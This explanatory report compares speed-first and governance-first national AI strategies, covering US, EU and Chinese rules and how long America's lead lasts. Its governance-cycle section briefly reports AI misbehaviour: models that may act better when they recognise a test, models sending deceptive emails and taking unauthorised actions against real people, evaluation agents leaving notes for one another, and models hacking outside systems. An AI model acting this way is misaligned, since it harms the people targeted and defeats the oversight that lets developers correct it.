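# First to Deploy or Best Governed: National AI Strategy and the Setting of International Norms

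## Two claims about how a country gains from AI

National AI strategy is the mix of laws, budgets, trade measures and diplomacy through which a government tries to shape artificial intelligence (AI) and its own position in a world that AI is changing. Since about 2022 the subject has centred on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build them. Governments disagree about how a country can gain the most from these models. According to the speed-first view, a country should secure the lead before it accepts rules that might slow it, and the leader will then set the rules for everyone else. According to the governance-first view, sound rules and institutions bring a country more than arriving first does, including more influence abroad.

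Governance quality means how well a country's rules and institutions find, reduce and correct the harms of AI. It is different from how strict the rules are or how many there are. A country with one testing requirement that its officials understand and enforce may govern AI better than a country with a long statute that nobody can apply.

At the end of 2026 the United States has the strongest developers, China follows closely, and the European Union (EU) has more influence through its rules than through its models. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. The US government spent 2025 removing rules but partly changed course in June 2026. President Trump signed an order that month asking companies to give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before release, according to Cameron's *Trump's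 new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023. It published a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after the American plan, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*. The EU has a general AI law, the AI Act, but the Commission has also looked for ways to lighten its burden on start-ups. In September 2026 Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

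### What "winning" can mean

Politicians in Washington usually describe all this as a race. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, ask how real the race is, and one reason the question is hard to answer is that "winning" covers at least four achievements:

- **Inventing first.** A country's researchers reach a new capability in the laboratory before anyone else.
- **First deployment.** Its developers put a new level of capability into real use before any other country's do. Its lead time is the number of months between reaching a capability and the closest rival matching it.
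- **Widest diffusion.** Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy, as distinct from its invention or first release.
- **Setting the rules.** Other countries end up following its standards, laws or expectations.

A country can manage one of these without the others. For example, it can invent a technology long before deploying it. The Chinese company Baidu held back its finished chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months while regulators completed a security assessment. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025), takes this case from the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

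Spreading AI through an economy is even more clearly separate from inventing it, and many governments are counting on that difference. Segal lists the EU, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea among the middle powers (countries with real diplomatic or economic weight but no developer at the AI frontier) that hope diffusion will matter at least as much as invention. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, thinks the hope is reasonable. He concedes that almost no state can control the whole AI stack of chips, data centres, models and applications. But open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have kept closing the gap to the frontier within months, so a country can get AI good enough for most strategic purposes without a frontier developer of its own. Späth concludes that coming first decides the contest between the United States and China, but that everybody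 else is in a different contest. Segal is less sure, because he thinks followers may never catch up if advanced models start to speed up AI research itself.

### Norms, standards, laws and treaties

"Setting the rules" needs the same unpacking, because countries follow one another's rules in several forms with different force.

A norm is a shared expectation about how states or developers should behave, whether or not it is law. One may be forming around pre-release review, in which a government or outside body tests a model before its general release. The June 2026 US order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). If developers submit their models anyway, and other governments come to expect it, the practice will be a norm.

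A technical standard is an agreed specification or test method, set by a standards body or by common use. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, publishes one that specifies how software attaches a record of origin to an image or video. Domestic law binds people and firms within one state's jurisdiction. For example, China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in effect since August 2023, require security assessments and algorithm filings. A treaty binds the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened one on AI for signature in 2024.

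At AI summits, governments mostly sign joint statements, which are meant to create norms by announcing them. Abiri is unimpressed by these statements. The Bletchley Declaration came out of the first such summit in 2023, and the only binding commitment he finds in it is to meet again.

### The case for speed

The White House stated the speed-first view in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025): "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", and will gain wealth and military strength as well. This claim is about size. It supports moving fast only if the country that arrives first ends up with the most developers, customers and computing power, which needs separate evidence. The White House compares the contest to the space race, which it counts as an American victory even though the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, so its own example suggests that a country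 can start second and still win.

The White House also expected to need more than size. The official summary of *America's AI Action Plan* commits it to driving adoption of American systems, computing hardware and standards throughout the world, and to turning the present advantage into an enduring alliance while keeping adversaries from free-riding. Another passage, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, recommends using the American position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to argue for approaches that promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence.

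Vice President JD Vance had made the domestic half of the argument five months earlier, at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. "Excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", he warned, in the transcript that Roll Call published as *Remarks* (2025). He argued that restrictions protect the companies already on top, and that an open regulatory environment had let Americans experiment and invest. More than half of the roughly $700 billion that forecasters expected the world to spend on AI in 2028, he said, would probably go to the United States. He contrasted this with the EU's data-protection law, which he said burdens smaller firms with legal costs and leads some of them to block European users. He also called for international regimes that foster the technology and invited other governments to follow the American model, so the speech was itself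 an attempt to spread a norm.

Critics see the push to deploy first as a sprint, but its supporters emphasise freedom. *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, presents the freedom to innovate and invest as the key to beating China. Supporters also make a security argument, as do people who take the dangers of AI seriously. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told Congress in 2023 that AI posed grave threats to national security within two to three years, but also that an American pause would hand power to adversaries with different values. Chinese leaders reason in a similar way. Abiri quotes Xi in 2018 urging China to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, and notes that Chinese regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the 2023 measures before issuing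 them.

### The case for governance

Abiri, who teaches at Peking University, shares this concern with national security but recommends the opposite policy. He argues that AI capabilities spread between rivals within months, so a country that gives up safeguards for speed accepts lasting risks in return for a short advantage. Its adversaries soon have the same dangerous tools. Rules that require screening of synthetic DNA orders, or make developers liable for harm, protect a country whichever country leads in AI.

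Abiri also disputes that rules mainly slow firms down. Firms can plan around common procedures, fixed deadlines and clear standards of evidence, but they have to guess when enforcement is sporadic. On Europe, he follows the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who grants that digital regulation costs money, especially for small firms, but blames the continent's technology gap far more on shallow and fragmented capital markets, punitive bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. If Bradford is right, Europe is weaker evidence for Vance's argument than he suggested. Democrats in Congress have also argued that well-designed guardrails would help the United States lead.

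Holders of this view rely on two further ideas to explain why good governance should bring influence abroad. One is the Brussels effect, Bradford's name for the spread of EU rules to other countries, which happens de facto when firms apply the rules everywhere and de jure when other governments copy them. The other is trust. Although Segal wants the United States to keep its lead, he warns that a government that politicises its dealings with the AI companies will erode foreign trust in American technology. China's government competes for trust on different terms. At the 2023 summit its delegate, Wu Zhaohui, said that countries of every size have equal rights to develop and use AI, which is a welcome message to governments that fear being excluded.

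### What the speed-first view has to assume

Abiri sums up the policy he opposes as "win first, tidy up later". He describes it as a bet that succeeds only if three assumptions all hold.

1. **The lead lasts.** A burst of speed turns into a gap that rivals cannot quickly close. Defenders point to the cost of data centres, to export controls on chips, and to the trouble of moving a business to another platform once it has built AI into its work.
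2. **Rules slow developers enough to matter.** Licensing, compulsory testing and disclosure cost so much time or money that removing them buys real acceleration. Abiri's label for this is the "low drag" assumption, which is confusing, since what it assumes is that the drag is high.
3. **Arriving first improves security on balance.** The advantages of reaching the frontier first outweigh the new vulnerabilities that come with fast, lightly governed deployment.

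The list is useful because evidence can bear on each item separately. But Abiri is a critic who wrote the argument he then attacks, and defenders may word its assumptions in ways that are harder to refute. They need not say that any single lead lasts, since a country that is always a few months ahead may benefit each time. Vance objected to "excessive" regulation, which is a weaker claim than saying that oversight in general is too burdensome. On security, a defender would compare an American lead with a Chinese one, not with a world in which nobody races. These weaker claims also justify less, since someone who holds only that excessive rules are harmful has given no reason to refuse an effective rule that imposes little burden.

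All three assumptions concern security and speed, and Abiri mentions only in passing that a lead might let a country establish dominant standards. The Action Plan's sentence about standards therefore depends on a fourth assumption, that a country can use its lead to set rules that others follow.

### Two routes to influence

Written out as causal chains, the two accounts of influence look like this:

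- Speed-first: first deployment → market share → technical standards → norms
- Governance-first: governance quality → trust or market access → imitation → norms

In the speed-first chain, the first country to offer a capability signs up users at home and abroad before there is an alternative, and keeps them if switching is hard. Once most of the market uses its products, their interfaces and test methods become the default, and standards bodies tend to write down what already works. Over time people come to regard those defaults as the proper way to behave. The chain can break at any step. A fast follower with a cheaper product may take the customers. Segal raises the possibility that AI companies could set technical and safety standards that preempt or constrain governments, in which case the standards would come from American companies rather than the US government. The last step is also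 a large one, because states can agree on a file format without agreeing on when a state ought to withdraw a dangerous model.

The governance-first chain has two branches at its second step. On the trust branch, foreign hospitals, banks and ministries prefer systems from a country whose oversight they trust. This works only if they can tell good oversight from bad. On the market-access branch, foreign firms accept a country's rules in order to sell there, which depends on the size of the market. A rich market with poor rules could export them just as well, so a finding that EU rules spread abroad would not by itself show that good rules do. Imitation can then fail too, because a parliament can copy the text of a law without having the engineers and inspectors who make it work.

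### Where the views overlap and where they collide

In practice, few governments hold only one of these views. The Action Plan includes research on making AI systems robust and controllable, an "evaluations ecosystem" for testing them, and government assessment of national security risks in frontier models. The European Commission has committed to making the EU a global leader in AI. China requires assessments before release but also pushes its developers to catch up. The White House still pursues dominance, but it agreed with Beijing in September 2026 to begin talks on the most advanced systems, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

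Deploying first and governing well also support each other. A country with no frontier developers will struggle to write tests for frontier models, because the companies that build them hold most of the knowledge about what they can do. A country whose products fail badly abroad may lose the market share it gained by moving quickly. The choice between the two strategies barely arises for a middle power, which cannot be first and has to decide whose systems to buy and whose rules to copy.

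The two views do conflict over timing, because testing takes weeks that a rival may use. Abiri attacks the belief that gaining a month on a rival always does more for a country's security than early oversight could do by lowering risk. The June 2026 order departs from that belief, since the administration asked developers for up to a month. It is unclear how far the request helps American influence, because other governments cannot copy a procedure they have not seen. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but was still withholding it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

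## What good governance of advanced AI consists of

Passing laws is only part of governing advanced AI well, although governments often cite their laws as proof that they do so. Someone also has to find out what a model can do, decide whether people may use it, and notice when that decision was wrong.

### The governance cycle

This work has seven steps, the last of which leads back to the first. Their order matters. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework because it reads like a list of duties, even though some of them cannot work until others are in place. For example, an auditor cannot tell whether a model is too dangerous until someone has decided how much danger is too much.

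1. Identify the danger. Developers and government specialists name the harms worth testing for, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and decide how bad a result would have to be. They need to know how attackers work as well as how the model works. The step fails when they look too narrowly. President Trump's order of June 2026 told officials to set their threshold by hacking ability, so a model that is dangerous only in biology could fall outside it.
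2. Test for it. The developer's staff, a government institute or a hired evaluator tries to make the model do the harmful thing. They need time, computing power and a version without the usual filters. They may miss a skill they did not know how to draw out, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Testing can also do harm. Britain's AI Security Institute gave two models internet access in July 2026 and turned off some safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails, as Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported.
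3. Decide on release. Someone with the authority to refuse weighs the test results, and the evidence that safeguards work, against the benefits of launching. Usually this is the developer's own management, which loses money by waiting. In September 2026 The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.
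4. Release in stages. The developer gives the model to a few trusted users first, such as hospitals and utilities that need to repair their software before attackers find the flaws. It widens access if the early users report few problems. This cannot work for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall a file that others have copied. It also gives a head start to whoever is on the list.
5. Monitor use. The developer searches its records for misuse and for actions that nobody requested. It can easily neglect the months before release, when its own staff and software agents already use the model. Nolan describes how OpenAI's researchers traced a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI confirmed in July 2026, back to early May. Agents evaluating an unreleased model had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository.
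6. Report incidents. The developer tells a regulator, and ideally its competitors, what happened and why. If reporting is optional, others may never learn of a shared weakness. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic and then Meta disclosed that models had reached real systems from badly configured test environments. The contractor in Meta's case said it was the same type of error.
7. Correct the rules. Legislators and regulators change thresholds and duties as evidence arrives. They can wait too long. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI warned in 2026 that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. They can also rewrite the rules because of lobbying, without having learned anything.

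The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, is a well-known version of this cycle. It is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, and it has four functions. "Map" means understanding where a system will operate and what could go wrong there (step 1). "Measure" covers testing and monitoring (steps 2 and 5). "Manage" covers acting on the results, including release, staging and incident response. "Govern" means assigning responsibility and keeping policies up to date, which runs through the whole cycle and includes step 7. The framework does not match the cycle exactly, because NIST wrote it for a single organisation managing its own risks and gave no role to a regulator who can overrule that organisation.

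### The European Union

The AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it regulates uses of AI. The heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing people for credit.

A separate chapter requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ basic arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

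The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets out procedures for meeting these duties. A company that signs the safety chapter states in advance how much risk it would accept and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

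Tanner and colleagues report that in the summer of 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to December 2027, while the Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August as planned. The standards bodies had not finished the specifications that would tell companies how to comply with the high-risk duties, some member states had not appointed the authorities to supervise them, and the Commission wanted to reduce the burden on business. The transparency rules require, for example, that a chatbot's users know they are dealing with a machine. The duties on frontier models also stayed in force, so the postponement helped frontier developers much less than it helped, say, a company selling recruitment software.

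### The United States

Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, so the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Developers must notify the state's emergency office of a critical safety incident within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and taking effect in January 2027, is similar but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

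Both laws may be short-lived, because the White House wants federal law to pre-empt, or override, the states' rules. Trump's order of December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), presents American leadership in AI as a route to "dominance across many domains". It directed the attorney general to challenge state laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, however, so the White House also drafted a policy framework for Congress. The framework would pre-empt state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), which listed it in July as not yet enacted. If Congress removed the state laws without replacing them, American developers would have few duties at home except those they had chosen.

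The federal government has three such voluntary arrangements. In the oldest, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, evaluates models before and after release. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and renegotiated earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

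Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after refusing to sign a draft on 21 May. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead, PBS reported. The final version cut the government's review period for AI models from a proposed 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

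Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", whom officials help to choose. The public may wait longer. Tanner and colleagues could find no stated purpose for the 30 days beyond identifying covered models, and they say it is unclear whether CAISI's testing will connect to the review.

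According to Nolan's sources, the unpublished framework that officials showed to companies at a meeting in August covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either term. It appears to exclude open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

The newest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Its text, as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), commits each company to four layers of control:

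1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports.

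*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the clause about hacking followed disclosures by three signatories that their models had reached outside systems during tests. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that the accord has no penalties, no limit on how fast companies develop their models and no duty to publish audit results. Basu reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

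### China

Chinese officials step in earlier. The Interim Measures require generative AI services that are offered to the public and could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. More than 300 services had registered by the end of 2024.

A national standard in effect since November 2025 describes the tests. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. Most of the listed risks concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A separate rule, in effect since September 2025, requires labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Some labels are visible to the user,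 and others are in the file's metadata.

Chinese experts also work on the dangers that concern Western frontier developers. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 covers loss of human control and help with weapons, but it is only guidance. The Interim Measures do not apply to a model that a company uses internally and does not offer to the public in China.

### One model in three places

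Suppose a developer has just finished a closed model that it wants to sell to the public as an assistant. Training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and the model is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The developer is a large domestic company in each place, so foreign ownership doesn't affect the comparison.

| Place | Who could delay or stop the model before release | Who could act afterwards |
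|---|---|---|
| United States | The developer. Federal officials may ask for up to 30 days, but they cannot refuse permission under the June order. | California's attorney general can seek penalties. Federal officials can try other powers, as they did with export restrictions in June 2026. |
| European Union | The developer, under its own safety framework. | The Commission can test the model, demand that the developer reduce a risk, or restrict or recall the model. |
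| China | The Cyberspace Administration, by withholding registration. | The same agency can demand changes or have the service suspended. |

The American developer would publish its California report and ask the NSA whether the model is covered. The model probably is, given its hacking skills, though the developer cannot look up the threshold. If the developer agrees to the review, it would wait up to a month and then give the model to the trusted partners. Meanwhile, an outside auditor might tell the board committee that the company's controls do not work. The accord commits the company to fixing the problem but has no rule about delaying a launch until then.

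In Europe, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold, which may happen well before training ends. If it signed the code, it must also give the AI Office a report on the model. It needs no approval to release the model, so a delay would most likely come from its own caution or from its lawyers. The Commission has strong legal power to recall a model, but that power is useful only if somebody notices the danger after people have started using the model.

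In China, the developer could wait months for permission to release the model, as Baidu did with ERNIE Bot, but could use it internally the whole time. China has the most power to stop a release, but its assessors would mostly examine the model's answers. A few politically unacceptable replies could hold the model back, while its skill at breaking into computers might get less attention.

### Six tests of quality

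The power to stop a model is one thing to look for in a governance system, but it is a poor guide to how well the system works. Six tests give a fuller picture.

A system needs *clear triggers*, so that developers can tell when a rule applies to them. California's trigger is clear because a company can count its training operations and look up its revenue. Developers can't tell whether the federal review applies to them because its threshold is classified, which also lets officials widen or narrow the review without public notice, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns. Some secrecy may be justified, since a published hacking test could show adversaries which skills to look for and developers how to score just below the threshold. California's trigger, though clear, is crude, because a small model can be more dangerous than a large one.

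Officials also need the *technical capacity* to test. CAISI has shown some by evaluating models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and publishing the results. The June order looks weaker. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order relies on existing budgets and doesn't make clear what resources the agencies will have to build the classified test. Staffing is a problem even at CAISI, where Axios reported that one director had to leave after four days.

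*Predictability* is different from clarity, because a government can change a clear rule overnight. SB 53 does well because its reporting deadlines are fixed. The federal review programme does badly, because the government had used export restrictions to take two Anthropic models off the market in the same month that it announced the programme. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that a programme is voluntary "in name only" when the administration punishes companies for refusing its requests. The EU also does badly, because it settled the postponement of its high-risk duties in the same summer that they were due to begin, so companies that had prepared on time gained little from doing so.

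For *enforcement*, one of the clearest successes came under an older law. In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there and restored it about a month later with an age check and better privacy notices. The White House Accord fails on this criterion, since Trump could call it only "morally binding". A signatory that skipped its audit would risk only embarrassment, if someone found out. The Commission has had its powers over frontier models only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge how it will use them.

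Britain's AI Security Institute at least partly meets the test of *independence from the regulated firms*. It relies on developers for early access to their models, but it still published the awkward results from its July evaluation. The accord does worse because each company chooses its own auditor. The companies at the August meeting in Washington also saw and could comment on rules that smaller competitors could not read. OpenAI itself argues in its proposal that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules.

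Finally, a system needs the *ability to revise* its rules without starting again. SB 53 meets this standard because it requires a state agency to review its definitions every year and recommend changes. The federal government has not met it. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the largest models to tell the government about them and share their safety tests. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and the Congressional Research Service observes that he then gave agencies some similar tasks in June 2026. For about sixteen months, officials might have been improving a system that they later had to rebuild.

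### Why strictness is a separate matter

None of the six tests measures how strict a rule is. The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic were about as strict as government restrictions can be, and they did badly on triggers and predictability. SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish and report information, does well on most of the tests. A strict system can also do well. Medicines regulators can keep a drug off the market, but they publish the evidence they require and the steps for getting approval.

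People who disagree about how strict AI governance should be can still agree on some of what makes it good. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants light regulation, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which wants stronger federal rules, joined other groups in a letter to Trump on 9 September asking for the framework to be public. Thierer would presumably want a published framework to contain much less than the letter's signatories would, but both object to secret rules.

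Passing the tests does not make a rule sufficient either. SB 53 is clear and predictable, but it would not have stopped the hypothetical model above, even if the developer's report showed the model was dangerous. Passing the tests is only a sign that a country can probably find and reduce harms.

The nearest thing to a score for good governance of advanced AI is the Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. Its 2024 edition ranked 188 governments on 40 indicators of how ready they were to use AI in public services. The indicators fall into three groups: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. A country gains points for having a national AI strategy, for example, or for good internet access. The index helps identify which governments have the basic means to adopt AI, but it does not show whether a regulator can test a frontier model,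 has ever enforced a rule or can stay independent of the companies it regulates.

The index also cannot settle the dispute between the speed-first and governance-first views, because its scores do not separate the strength of a country's industry from the quality of its government. The United States came first in 2024 largely because of its technology companies.

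## How long a lead lasts and what it brings

The speed-first view works only if America's lead in frontier models lasts long enough to use, and using it brings something that a country a few months behind cannot get. By public measurements, the lead at the end of 2026 is about three months in general ability and four to seven months in hacking. That is quite a lot of time for repairing software, though little for winning a market.

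### Measuring the lead

Most measurements compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service, with open-weight models. This is also a rough comparison of the United States and China, because the best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese.

For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. The scores come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

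The 93 days would have been 64 if Raschka had measured on 4 November, when Moonshot released the weights. The lag grows by a day each day until the follower's next launch, when it drops. Measured at launch, the Chinese models' lag has shrunk from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. That is only three launches, though, and averages from the research group Epoch AI moved the other way. Its *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026.

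Older figures suggest a much closer contest. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 compared models using scores from a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.26 percent in January 2024 to 1.70 percent in February 2025. These figures are now out of date, and a percentage gap in voting scores can't be converted into a lead in months.

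The lag also depends on the subject of the test. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used an index of hacking ability, on which GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a slightly smaller lag for slightly older models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

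Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete about half the time. Closed models managed tasks 1.74 times as long, and their task length was doubling every 5.5 months. Open models therefore lagged by 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or about 4.4 months.

| Measurement | What it compares | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
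| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |

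US government tests suggest that China lags less in hacking than it does overall. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the June 2026 model matched an American model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in hacking. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag of open models at four to six months on public benchmarks, which anyone can download, and eight to ten on private ones. The difference probably arises because developers can train on the public questions, deliberately or not. Raschka warns that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so outsiders do not know the true lead.

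### What keeps a leader ahead

Computing power is America's largest advantage. A developer with more chips can train bigger models, try more ideas at once and serve more customers. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite photographs to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling units and estimated how much heat those could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips filled the buildings in operation. They estimated that these chips were equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, with a 90 percent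 range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

But one site is a poor guide to a country's computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates for the whole of China, 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The first counts chips, including smuggled ones and those that Chinese companies can use through Western cloud services. The second is inferred from how much AI the country uses, with much admitted guesswork. On either estimate, Horinger would hold about 3 percent of China's total. On Bogaart and colleagues' figures, the gap between the two countries is about sevenfold, half the gap between the two sites.

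American export controls help preserve that gap by restricting China's access to the best AI chips and to the equipment for making its own. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

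Switching is hard at this layer too. Programmers have built their AI work on Nvidia's CUDA software, and the Chinese alternatives are buggy and badly documented. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* therefore expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them.

The models themselves are easier to switch, since a business can often do so by editing a few lines of code. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes a software executive who said the use of open-weight models had surged because the flagship models were "too expensive". An investor in the same article expected open models to eventually handle 95 percent of business queries. Switching will probably get harder as companies let AI agents hold their records and act on their accounts.

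Money and users can also extend a lead. A company with paying customers can raise more for its next data centre. It can also see which answers those customers accept or correct, and use that data to train the next version. A downloaded model need not send any such data back to its developer. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies training on this kind of data as the first clear technical area that closed developers could dominate.

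### How followers catch up

Having seven times the computing power has produced a lead of roughly three months, which seems small for such a large advantage. One reason is that following takes fewer resources than leading, because the follower knows that a thing is possible and often roughly how to do it. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* reports that Kimi K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's main index, although its developer, Moonshot, has far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI.

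The cost of a given level of AI performance also falls quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 13-fold a year on average. It fell fastest just after a model first reached the score, by 66 percent a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. At the early rate, someone who buys the same performance three months later pays about a third of what the first model's customers paid, and someone who buys it six months later pays about a ninth.

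These are the costs of running a model, so they do not directly measure how much cheaper training becomes. The economist Alex Tabarrok also doubts that falling costs favour followers. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), he points out that the leading companies' models are getting cheaper to run at any given level of capability too, so open models threaten them less than it appears.

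Followers can also catch up more directly, by adapting models whose weights other companies have published instead of paying to train their own from scratch. Chinese companies publish the best of these models, partly to win goodwill abroad, so the practice now helps other countries catch up more than it helps China.

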